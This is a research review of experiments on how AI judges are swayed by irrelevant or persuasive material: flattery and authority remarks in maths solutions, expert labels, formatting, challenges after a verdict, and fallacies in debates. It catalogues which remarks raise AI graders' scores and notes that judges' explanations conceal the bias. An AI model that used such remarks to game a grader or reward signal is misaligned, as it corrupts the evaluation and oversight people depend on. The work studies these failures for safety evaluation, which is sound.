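Suppose two annotators each label 90% of the arguments in a debate relevant. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the arguments. If they agree on 90%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Most arguments in an ordinary debate probably are relevant, so annotators can agree on 90% of them and still disagree a lot about the few that aren't. κ also becomes unstable when nearly every item gets the same label, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns about its own ratings of AI-written legal text.

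Even experts disagree a lot about argument quality. Three of them rated online debate posts on all 15 dimensions of the taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues, which include local relevance (whether a premise bears on the conclusion) and global relevance (whether the argument helps resolve the issue). Their agreement (α) ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, according to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020). Nobody should therefore expect a model to match such ratings perfectly.

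Better instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two coders used a codebook to apply the same taxonomy to discussions of software usability and reached an average κ of 0.77. Narrower questions may help even more. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) asked whether an AI response includes a given point, dismisses it or leaves it out. Two people agreed with a κ of 0.85 on 200 cases, and an AI judge agreed with them at 0.90 and 0.89. That question is about presence, not relevance, but researchers could break relevance down in the same way, by asking "Does this give a reason to think the bridge was sound?" instead of "How relevant is this?"

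At the other extreme, in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated the relevance of AI answers about financial reports, and their agreement (α) was between 0.008 and 0.125. The models' average relevance scores were fairly close, so there may have been little real difference in relevance for the experts to agree on.

### Can models label it?

Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024), in *ConQRet*, compared AI ratings with expert ratings of 320 arguments from the same debate corpus. They gave GPT-4o the experts' definitions and had it rate all 15 dimensions at once. The order of the dimensions affected the ratings, so they averaged its ratings over three different orders. They also list earlier results from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, which asked models about one dimension at a time.

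| Compared with the experts (α) | Local relevance | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| PaLM 2, one dimension at a time | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, one dimension at a time | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, all dimensions at once | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5, all at once, average of three orders | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, all at once, average of three orders | 0.52 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o did better than crowd workers on local relevance and worse on global relevance, where it agreed with the experts less than on any other dimension. This is weak evidence that models can tell whether a premise supports a conclusion but not whether the argument helps with the question, because GPT-3.5 went from 0.64 to 0.18 on global relevance when the prompt changed. The earlier study had also reworded the definitions, so the format of the prompt may not be the only cause. All of these models are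 now old, and the table is better evidence of how easily such ratings change than of what current models can do.

In another test, Dhole and colleagues took the documents that a search system had retrieved for a controversial question and replaced up to 70% of them with random documents from other topics. When they asked a model for one overall relevance score, it gave 0.92 with no replacements and 0.91 with half the documents replaced. When they asked about each document separately, the model's estimate of the share that was relevant fell from 0.55 to 0.17, close to the true fall from 0.51 to 0.10. So a judge may notice irrelevant items one by one but overlook them when it scores the whole. However, random documents are easier to spot than irrelevant arguments in a debate, which usually share the question's subject.

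Models may also be biased towards calling things relevant. In *NormasTCU* (2026), people and models rated search results in Brazilian Portuguese. Agreement (κ) was between 0.41 and 0.60 for most pairs of a person and a model, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 between people. The paper attributes the lower agreement partly to the models' bias towards higher relevance ratings. The models agreed with each other more than people did, at 0.63 to 0.91, so a researcher who used several models to label a debate could see high agreement and mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

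### Comparing arguments and naming fallacies

Instead of rating arguments one at a time, a model can pick the better of two. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 13,952 pairs of arguments, on their logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They then turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γ and assumes that

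P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The best model, Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its prompt, reached a κ of 0.493 with human choices. In the same study, random choice scored 0.286 and always answering "A" scored about 0.43. Random answers should score about 0 on a statistic that corrects for chance, so these κ values can't be compared with those from other studies. The model matched the human annotator's answer 52.9% of the time, about six percentage points more than always answering "A" did.

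The rankings are more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.477 between the model's ranking and the human one, against 0.121 for always answering "A." The model therefore picked up something about quality, but the study doesn't show whether it picked up relevance. Local relevance was only one part of logical quality and global relevance one part of dialectical quality, and nobody scored either separately. The dataset also has only one crowd worker's choice for each pair, so it doesn't show how often a second person would have disagreed.

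*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 46 tasks from 33 datasets. Assessing argument quality was the hardest of the four skills it scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.477 on this skill.

The models were good at spotting personal attacks, with Llama-3.3-70b reaching an F1 of 0.873. When they had to choose among 13 fallacies, the best of the three models analysed in detail scored 0.514, and when they had to find and name fallacies in election debates, none scored above 0.126. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since detecting a personal attack is a yes-or-no question. It is also easier than judging relevance, because an insult can be recognised from the text alone, while deciding whether a remark about someone's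 honesty matters to the argument requires knowing what the argument depends on.

Ajjour and colleagues found that emotional language caused some of the errors, and they give examples, though not counts:

- One sentence blames "lousy people" for leaving thousands of pets homeless and hungry. The dataset calls this an appeal to emotion, but Mistral-22b called it a fallacy of relevance.
- Another says there must be objective right and wrong, since otherwise torturing babies for fun could be right. The dataset again says appeal to emotion, and Llama-3.3-70b said false dilemma, meaning that the argument offers only two options when there are more.
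- A student demands an A because she studied during her grandmother's funeral and passed up a heart transplant. Qwen3-32b considered the correct label, appeal to emotion, then went on to other fallacies and ran out of space before answering.

 

The first two aren't clear mistakes, since an appeal to emotion can also be a fallacy of relevance, and the second argument is arguably a false dilemma. The sentence about pets has no obvious conclusion, so nobody can say whether its premise is relevant. The third is a real failure and a common one. When told to think step by step, Qwen3-32b failed to finish in 78% of the reasoning tasks. Ajjour and colleagues gave it random labels in those cases, so its step-by-step scores partly reflect the limit on its output length.

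### Labelling whole debates

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, come closer to the task of an AI judge. They collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and an AI model, and had five professional annotators label the arguments. One question was whether all, some or none of the reasons were relevant to the speaker's thesis. This is internal relevance, so a perfectly relevant reason for a thesis that doesn't address the question would still get full marks.

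The annotators agreed very well on the questions about arguments, with an average κ of 0.86, but their κ on who had won was only 0.41. Of the four models that labelled the same debates, GPT-4o did best on relevance, with a κ of 0.61. No model averaged more than about 0.3 across all the questions. The models tended to default to one label, and often labelled something as not an argument when the annotators had treated it as one.

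The models' verdicts often didn't match their own scores. When de Wynter and Yuan added up the points for each side's arguments, the human annotators had picked the side with the higher total 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 only 35%. A judge asked to score each argument may therefore not base its verdict on those scores.

The AI debaters were persuasive. Among people who listened to the debates without knowing an AI was involved, 62% reported changing their position. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. That goes further than the evidence, because different models did the arguing and the labelling, and a model can disagree with annotators and still understand the debate. But the results do show that skill at producing persuasive arguments doesn't guarantee skill at labelling them.

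Annotators also have to agree on where one argument ends and the next begins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 AI-written legal submissions and agreed on the number for only one, because one assistant consistently split the text into fewer arguments. One annotator might therefore count an irrelevant remark as a separate argument, while another treats it as a harmless part of a good one.

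### What to measure

Once the material is labelled, the simplest measure is *accuracy loss*, the share of correct verdicts without the irrelevant material minus the share with it. It requires questions with known answers, and it can miss a large effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 AI judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting that answer. Plausible explanations lowered average accuracy by less than two points, but the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Accuracy changed little because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers.

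To see what had changed, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, r the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(w) − z(r) and c = ½[z(w) + z(r)].

The number d′ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and c measures how strict it is. The explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 and left d′ about the same on average, so they mainly made the judges more lenient. These explanations supported the answer, so the experiment varied plausibility, not relevance, but the distinction between d′ and c also applies to irrelevant material. A judge in a debate can't be lenient to both sides, so if irrelevant material makes it more lenient, the side that uses the material benefits.

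The *reversal rate* is the share of decisions that change when someone adds or alters material. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it ignores the direction of the change. If an irrelevant passage moves 12 verdicts out of 100 towards the side that used it and 5 away from that side, the reversal rate is 17% but the side's net gain is 7 points. Some reversals would have happened anyway, since Yagubyan found that verdicts can flip when identical comparisons are repeated.

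For judges that give scores, *score inflation* is the average score of an answer with the irrelevant material minus the average score of the same answer without it. Inflation leaves a ranking unchanged if every answer benefits equally, but this is unlikely in training because only some answers will contain the material.

The best single measure for debates is the *shift toward the treated side*. Researchers add the passage to side A in one version of a debate and to side B in another, and calculate

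shift = ½ × [A's win rate with the passage on A − A's win rate with the passage on B].

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this formula in an experiment with 369 human judges and estimated the win rates with a statistical model. The subtraction removes any constant preference for one side. If a judge always favours A by five points, those five points are in both win rates and cancel out.

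A win rate records only who won, which *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) calls a coarse measurement that hides much information. A passage can lower a judge's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 60% without changing the verdict. Asking judges for a probability would reveal the drop.

### A worked example

Suppose side A wins 62% of the time when an irrelevant passage is on A, and 41% when the same passage is on B. In a separate test, researchers add neutral text of the same length to each side in turn. (All the numbers are hypothetical.)

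| Added text | A wins with the text on A | A wins with the text on B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | 62% | 41% | 10.5 points |
| Neutral text of equal length | 57% | 43% | 7 points |

The irrelevant passage shifts verdicts by (62 − 41)/2 = 10.5 points. Neutral text shifts them by 7, so only 3.5 points are due to the passage's content. Reporting only the first row would make the effect of content look three times as large as it was. The subtraction assumes that the effects of length and content add up, which may not be exactly true.

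Accuracy would reveal almost nothing here. If A is always correct and wins 52% of the time with no added text, adding the passage to A raises accuracy by 10 points and adding it to B lowers accuracy by 11, for an average loss of half a point.

The remaining 3.5 points could also be noise. With 200 independent verdicts for each of the four win rates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +10 points. Detecting an effect of this size four times out of five would take roughly 1,550 verdicts for each win rate, or about 6,200 in total. Using the same debates in every condition would reduce that number. An AI judge can supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but recruiting people to give that many would be expensive.

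Labelling errors can make a judge appear to give weight to irrelevant arguments when it gives them none. Suppose a fifth of the passages labelled irrelevant are in fact relevant, and a perfect judge correctly shifts by 20 points on each of those and doesn't shift on the others. Its average shift across all the passages labelled irrelevant would be 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

### Controls

Matching the length of the added text is easy, but finding neutral text is harder. Cai and colleagues tried two kinds of filler. Generic text in the shape of an explanation made their judges slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from another question in the same field made all 14 judges stricter, and they rejected correct answers 30.7 points more often. If filler makes a judge less favourable to the side that uses it, subtracting its effect overstates the effect of the irrelevant passage. In the worked example,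 filler that shifted the judge 4 points against its own side would raise the difference from 3.5 to 14.5. Researchers should therefore report the shift for each kind of text as well as the difference. It would also help to add a relevant passage of the same length, because a judge that shifts by 11 points for relevant material and 10.5 for irrelevant material barely distinguishes between them.

The order of the two sides also needs swapping. In tests by Ajjour and colleagues, Mistral-22b answered "better" rather than "worse" in 89% of 3,000 comparisons of arguments. Adding the irrelevant passage to each side in turn cancels a fixed preference like this, but not an advantage that depends on where the passage appears. For example, an irrelevant remark may work better in the final speech, when the opponent can no longer reply.

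A test of whether emotional appeals sway a judge has to keep the argument's correctness fixed. If a model rewrites an argument to make it more emotional, it may also drop a fact or introduce a mistake, and a judge that changes its verdict may be responding to that. It is safer to insert an emotional passage and leave the rest of the argument unchanged, with the passage on the correct side in half of the cases.

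Finally, researchers should run each comparison several times to separate the effect of the passage from random variation. Consistent answers can still be poor. In Ocampo and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B gave the same verdict in all three runs on every pair, yet it agreed with the human annotators less than 40% of the time on average under every prompt.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have labelled debate transcripts with a typology of relevance and then tested both AI and human judges on them. Several have done part of this. De Wynter and Yuan labelled relevance in debates that people and models also judged, but they were testing whether models label debates as people do, not whether irrelevant arguments win. Liu and colleagues inserted manipulative material into debates with known answers, but their categories were anchoring, jargon, length and a mixture of fallacies,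 only some of which concern relevance. They also used AI judges only to screen the debates, keeping a manipulated debate if it moved at least one of six models towards the manipulated side and none away. Because of this selection, the debates can't give a fair estimate of how often AI judges are fooled.

Other studies use different labels or different tasks. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) uses its own scheme to sort arguments into types such as causal and moral. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) has a category for advocates who dodge a question by changing the subject, but it tests whether simulated judges push back, not how they rule. *Judge AI* (2026) compares how AI and human judges respond to a legally irrelevant factor, sympathy for the defendant, in a court case instead of a debate.

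The missing study would start with debates about questions that have known answers. Annotators would agree on how to divide the transcripts into arguments, then answer four separate questions about each one: does the premise bear on the speaker's conclusion, does that conclusion bear on the debate question, is the premise true, and does the conclusion follow from it? They would need to know what information the judge had, but they shouldn't know which side won.

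The researchers would then insert relevant, irrelevant and neutral passages of equal length on each side in turn, without first checking which ones fool an AI judge. People and AI judges would see the same transcripts under the same instructions and give probabilities as well as verdicts. If annotators disagreed about a passage's relevance, the researchers would analyse it separately instead of labelling it by majority vote, because it isn't clearly a mistake for a judge to give weight to a passage that half the annotators consider relevant.

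## Controlled experiments on graded answers

Researchers can test whether a judge gives weight to irrelevant material by adding the material to a finished answer and having the judge grade both versions. The addition doesn't change how correct the answer is, so any systematic change in the grade must come from the addition. Experiments like this show that AI judges do respond to such additions, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and some additions lower the grade.

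### Persuasive remarks in maths solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on maths, where persuasive language does not affect whether a solution is correct. The researchers took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen judges, all now old, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive remark.

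The remarks fell into seven categories:

- **Consistency:** the judge has approved similar reasoning before.
- **Reciprocity:** the author worked hard on the solution and trusts the judge to reward that.
- **Identity:** the judge values logic and accuracy, and so does this solution.
- **Authority:** an expert has checked the solution.
- **Flattery:** the judge is too knowledgeable to miss the solution's merits.
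- **Majority:** most people agree with the solution.
- **Pity:** the author wrote the solution under difficult circumstances.

The main results cover four judges on six benchmarks, giving 24 cases for each category. Hwang and colleagues measured each category's strength by averaging only the cases where the score went up. The last column below averages all 24 published changes, including the decreases.

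| Remark | Cases where the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Most of these effects were small. In the largest, a consistency remark raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on competition problems by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. On average, consistency remarks added about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

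Every judge gave higher scores for at least some of the remarks, and in that sense Hwang and colleagues are right to conclude that every judge is vulnerable. But GPT-4o lowered its scores by 2.6% to 6.5% on all six benchmarks when a solution claimed majority support. Its scores fell by 0.7% when averaged over all seven categories, so an author who picked a remark at random would have lost marks on average. An author who knew what worked on GPT-4o would have chosen reciprocity, which raised its scores on five of the six benchmarks.

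Flattery and reciprocity are clearly irrelevant, but not all of the remarks are strictly so. An expert's approval, if real, would be some evidence of correctness, although it should add little for a judge who can check every line. The published example of a pity remark also admits that the solution may have limitations, which is a relevant reason to look harder for mistakes. A judge that lowered its score may therefore have been reacting to that admission instead of the hardship.

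Each remark also made the solution longer, and the experiment compared the longer version with the bare solution rather than with one that had a neutral sentence added. The extra length could account for part of the rises in score, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because consistency and pity remarks both add about a sentence and they moved scores in opposite directions. Every solution was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the remarks made judges more lenient in general or worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

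### Combinations, larger judges and warnings

Pairs of remarks raised scores more than single remarks did. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, adding a consistency remark raised scores by an average of 2.4% across the six benchmarks, and adding an identity remark raised them by 1.5%. Adding both raised them by 7.8%, about twice the sum of the separate effects. This pair had the largest effect of the 21 possible pairs, and Hwang and colleagues give results only for the ten strongest.

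They also had the same judge compare two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. Solution A won 36% of the time, B won 41%, and the rest were ties. After they added a consistency remark to A, it won 42% and B won 40.5%. Nearly all of A's extra wins came from former ties, which suggests that the remark decided close comparisons more often than it reversed clear ones. A six-point change on 100 problems may be partly noise, and they didn't test the remark on B, so the results don't show how much it favors whichever solution contains it.

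Hwang and colleagues conclude that using a larger judge gives little protection against persuasion. Persuasive remarks raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B more often than those given by the 8B version. But this comparison counts only score increases. For the four judges with results in the main text, the average score change over all categories was +2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, +1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B, +1.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.7% for GPT-4o. By this measure, the stronger judges were harder to fool, though four judges are too few to establish a trend.

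Telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution reduced the effects of consistency and pity, but left those of identity and reciprocity about the same. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to inflate scores further, because it often built the persuasive language into its justification. Hwang and colleagues ran these tests on one judge and one benchmark.

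### Rhetoric or apparent support?

The remarks in these solutions accompanied the mathematics without arguing for any step of it. Cai and colleagues gave 14 judges of image questions explanations that argued for the proposed answer, and these had much larger effects. They wrote some explanations plainly and others using 41 persuasion techniques, so the experiment also separated the effect of rhetoric from the effect of support for the answer.

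The rhetoric made no difference on average. Plain explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and persuasive ones by 12.5. Three AI models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked. Threats, rated highest, reduced rejections by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated lowest, by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed between judges, so a phrase that works on one judge may not work on another.

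Explanations also overturned some confident verdicts. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when the answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic filler.

These explanations were relevant, even when they were false. Every judge became stricter when shown explanations borrowed from other questions, which suggests that AI judges can penalise irrelevance when it is obvious. An irrelevant argument that seems to support the answer would be a harder test.

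### Challenges after the verdict

People can also try to persuade a judge after it has decided. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts, then challenged the verdicts without changing the answers. They sometimes only expressed doubt, sometimes said that outside experts disagreed, and sometimes gave reasons for preferring a particular answer.

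The judges rarely changed their verdicts unless they were challenged. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges in favour of the rejected answer reversed 49% of verdicts overall, and those that appealed to experts reversed 74%. Appeals to experts reversed more verdicts than reasoned challenges did, even though only the reasoned challenges addressed the answers' merits.

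Every challenge named the answer that the judge had rejected, and there were only two answers to choose from, so any change of mind was a move towards the named answer. A judge might have found the challenge convincing, or it might have treated any challenge at all as a sign that it had made a mistake. The design therefore can't show that these judges can be talked into whatever the challenger wants.

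Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which they chose the named answer without regard to the first verdict, so about half the challenges agreed with the judge. A judge that follows challenges should keep its verdict when a challenge supports it. They defined net steering as

P(verdict matches the named answer after a challenge) − P(verdict matches it after a neutral request).

Two hypothetical judges each face 50 challenges that oppose their verdicts and 50 that support them, and neither changes its verdict after a neutral request.

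| Judge | Reversals when opposed | Reversals when supported | Reversal rate | Net steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the challenge | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20% | +20 points |
| Is unsettled by any challenge | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 0 |

The real judges resembled the judge in the bottom row of the table. They reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, and net steering was −1.8 points. The published figures imply that they reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it agreed with them. Arguments did not persuade the judges to make the reversals in the second group, because those challenges told them they were right. Authority challenges still had the highest reversal rate, at 31.7%.

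However, balancing the targets can't by itself explain the fall from 49% to 19.4%. In the second version, about half the challenges still opposed the judge's verdict. If those had succeeded 49% of the time, as in the first version, they alone would have reversed about 24% of all verdicts, more than the 19.4% total that Dutta and Moharir observed. The wording of the challenges or something else about the procedure probably changed as well.

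A judge can be unsafe even with zero net steering, because someone who can see the verdict will challenge it only after losing. Under the second version's figures, that person would overturn about 18% of their losses without risking any wins. A model that has to write its answer before the judge decides can't limit its challenges to losses.

In the first version, 64% of the reversals with human preference labels moved the verdict away from the answer people preferred. Most reversals went in this direction because 68% of the original verdicts agreed with people. When challenged, judges reversed a smaller share of the verdicts that agreed with people (45%) than of those that didn't (54%).

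The judges' stated confidence was little help in predicting which verdicts would be reversed, since it was between 70 and 100 for every verdict. Disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor. In the first version, challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had initially disagreed, and 43% where they had agreed.

When the judges reversed a decision, their new explanations shared little wording with the old ones. Dutta and Moharir interpret this as rationalisation after the fact. It might be, but a judge that reversed its decision for a better reason would also write a different explanation.

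### Labels that claim expertise

Authority can affect a judge even when no one challenges the judge. In *The Silent Judge*, researchers attached source labels to answers and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two judge models, one of them GPT-4o, most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those from an ordinary person, an AI model and an unknown source, in that order. They also favoured answers labelled "new" over those labelled "old."

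The judges' explanations almost never mentioned these labels and instead justified the verdicts by the qualities of the answers. A developer who checked the explanations for signs of bias would therefore have found very little, even though the labels changed verdicts in the experiment.

The "expert" label, like an author's job title, may deserve some weight if experts are right more often. Without knowing how much more often they are right, nobody can tell how much of the label's effect was a mistake.

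*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) comes closer to a case where the label should not affect the score, because the judge is an agent that can check the facts with tools. In one example, the task was to move 200 rows of data to a new database. One copy of the judge received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work, and another received no note. Both checked the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The copy without the note scored the work 0.99, while the copy with the note scored it 0.70 and failed it. The note was relevant, since a real expert's warning is worth investigating, but the judge still deferred to it after its own check had shown the work was complete.

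### Format, tone and length

Researchers usually start with a list of suspected biases and test each one. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from a team at Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead started with cases where AI judges disagreed with people and identified which features of the answers might explain the difference. The team then took cases where judges and people agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and counted how many verdicts changed.

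Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing an average of 28.6% of verdicts, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. A focus on implementation reversed an average of 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, which reversed 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

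Some of these verdicts might have changed anyway, as 13.6% did when Yagubyan repeated comparisons. Other judges may be more consistent, as Dutta and Moharir's were, but the figures for jargon and narrative structure are low enough that ordinary variation could explain much of them.

A rewrite can also change more than style. A "comprehensive" list may include points the original left out, and an answer focused on implementation may be more useful to someone who asked how to do something. People stated their preferences before the rewrite, and some of them might also have changed their minds after reading it. The result for lists is large enough to be worrying, but it is better evidence that presentation affects verdicts than that irrelevant arguments do.

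In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik also found that presentation mattered much more than the order of the answers. Across five judges, style bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Position bias scores never exceeded 0.04.

Length had no consistent effect across the five judges. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers at −0.12. When one answer was cut off before the end, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they were not judging by length alone.

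In experiments on irrelevant material, a single correction for length won't work for every judge. Padding that helps an answer with a Llama judge might hurt it with Claude Sonnet 4, and averaging the two could hide both effects, so each judge needs its own comparison with neutral text.

Judges also sometimes pass answers that have no substance at all.

### Good answers to the wrong question

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested relevance more directly. It introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time, far more often than people usually agree about chatbot answers.

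To make many of the harder pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and searched for a similar one that asked for something different. If the first asked how to prune roses, the second might ask how to plant them. A relatively weak model answered the first instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. Both answers were then presented as responses to the first instruction, so the second answer was often more polished but off-task. In this report's terms, it had topical relevance but no external relevance.

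GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of 100 ordinary pairs but only 64.2% of pairs made in this way. Adding general rules to the prompt, including one that put following the instruction first, raised its accuracy on the latter to 78.7%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging, it reached 85.4%. Much of the original failure was therefore due to how the prompt framed the task.

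ChatGPT and two open models scored below chance on LLMBar's harder pairs. ChatGPT scored low partly because Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. LLMBar therefore can't show how often judges prefer off-task answers in ordinary use. It also pits relevant answers against more polished ones, so a wrong choice might mean that the judge failed to detect the irrelevance or that it detected it but gave more weight to the writing.

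### Do more capable judges resist better?

Newer judges do much better on LLMBar. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that GLM-5.1, the best judge tested, was right on 90.0% of the pairs. GPT-4's 2023 results with a plain prompt work out to about 76%, although the two studies used different prompts.

Yang and colleagues also tested how bias changes with capability, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four releases of MiniMax M2. They swapped the order of the answers and, separately, added a fixed passage of harmless padding. When the order changed, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of pairs, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Measured bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

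The padding result is more useful here, but it doesn't separate the effect of content from that of length, and neither do the padded lists that Zheng and colleagues tested. The stronger judges were much less sensitive to the padding, but it still affected them.

Accuracy on LLMBar and the rate of order-related reversals had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. Some of this correlation is expected because a judge that picks a different answer after the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that does this in 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy across the two orders. The judges also come from only two families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them.

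A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge, either. The four MiniMax releases showed no statistically reliable improvement from one to the next, and among the Qwen3 models only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests 12 kinds of bias, found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

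Cai and colleagues tested more recent judges and found mixed results. When wrong answers came with plausible explanations, open models' rejection rates fell by about 20 points on average, but those of four of the six proprietary models fell by only 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to respond little to the content of the explanations, while GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, explanations misled GPT-5.6 Luna too on a separate set of questions.

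### From grades to debates

These experiments hold the answer fixed, so they can show that an addition caused a change in the grade. A study that only observed which answers win could not show this, because flattering or well-formatted answers might also be better in other ways. The causal result matters wherever a judge grades answers one at a time. In training, even a tenth of a point can matter if it decides which of several equally wrong solutions gets the most reward.

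These experiments don't show what would happen if an opponent could reply. Nobody in them pointed out that effort doesn't make a proof valid, or that a polished answer was about the wrong topic. A one-sentence reply might be enough to remove the effect. But a debater who uses part of a limited turn to dismiss flattery has less room to explain the actual mistake, and the judge may remember the flattery anyway. Even Dutta and Moharir's challenges, which look a little like a debate, were one-sided, since nobody defended the verdict the judge had already reached.

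## Controlled experiments on arguments and debates

Arguments, unlike maths solutions, are meant to persuade, so researchers testing AI judges on them have to separate good persuasion from bad. Few have done this by varying how relevant the arguments are. Most have varied the type of fallacy, the skill of the advocate or whether the judge already agrees, so their results are only indirect evidence about how judges treat irrelevant arguments.

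### Red herrings and other fallacies

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built LoFa, a benchmark of 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers to 1,952 factual questions. AI models wrote the arguments in ten versions, one for each of ten fallacies. This makes it possible to compare red herrings and personal attacks with faults of logic such as circular reasoning. The test has three steps:

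1. The model answers a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test continues only if it gives the right answer (oxygen).
2. The model reads a bare claim that the answer isn't oxygen. The test continues only if it doesn't accept this.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same fallacy, and answers the question again after each one.

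The resistance score is the share of cases reaching the last step in which the model still hasn't switched to the wrong answer after three arguments. Saying that it is unsure counts as resisting. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for six models, all now old. (A few of the averages that Shen and colleagues print don't match their detailed results, so these come from the detailed results.)

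| Model | Red herring | Personal attack | Appeal to authority | Straw man | Equivocation | Average of five faults of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 78% | 59% | 44% | 26% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 87% | 72% | 45% | 20% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 90% | 80% | 57% | 29% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 74% | 40% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 86% | 67% | 78% | 80% | 88% |
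| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 89% | 80% | 85% | 87% | 92% |

The five faults of reasoning are hasty generalisation, slippery slope, false dilemma, false cause and circular reasoning. Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist these better than fallacies of "distraction and distortion," but the table only partly supports this. Red herrings, the clearest example of distraction, had no more effect than faults of reasoning on any of the six models, and personal attacks were also fairly weak. The group appears more effective because of straw men, appeals to authority and equivocation (using a word in two senses within one argument).

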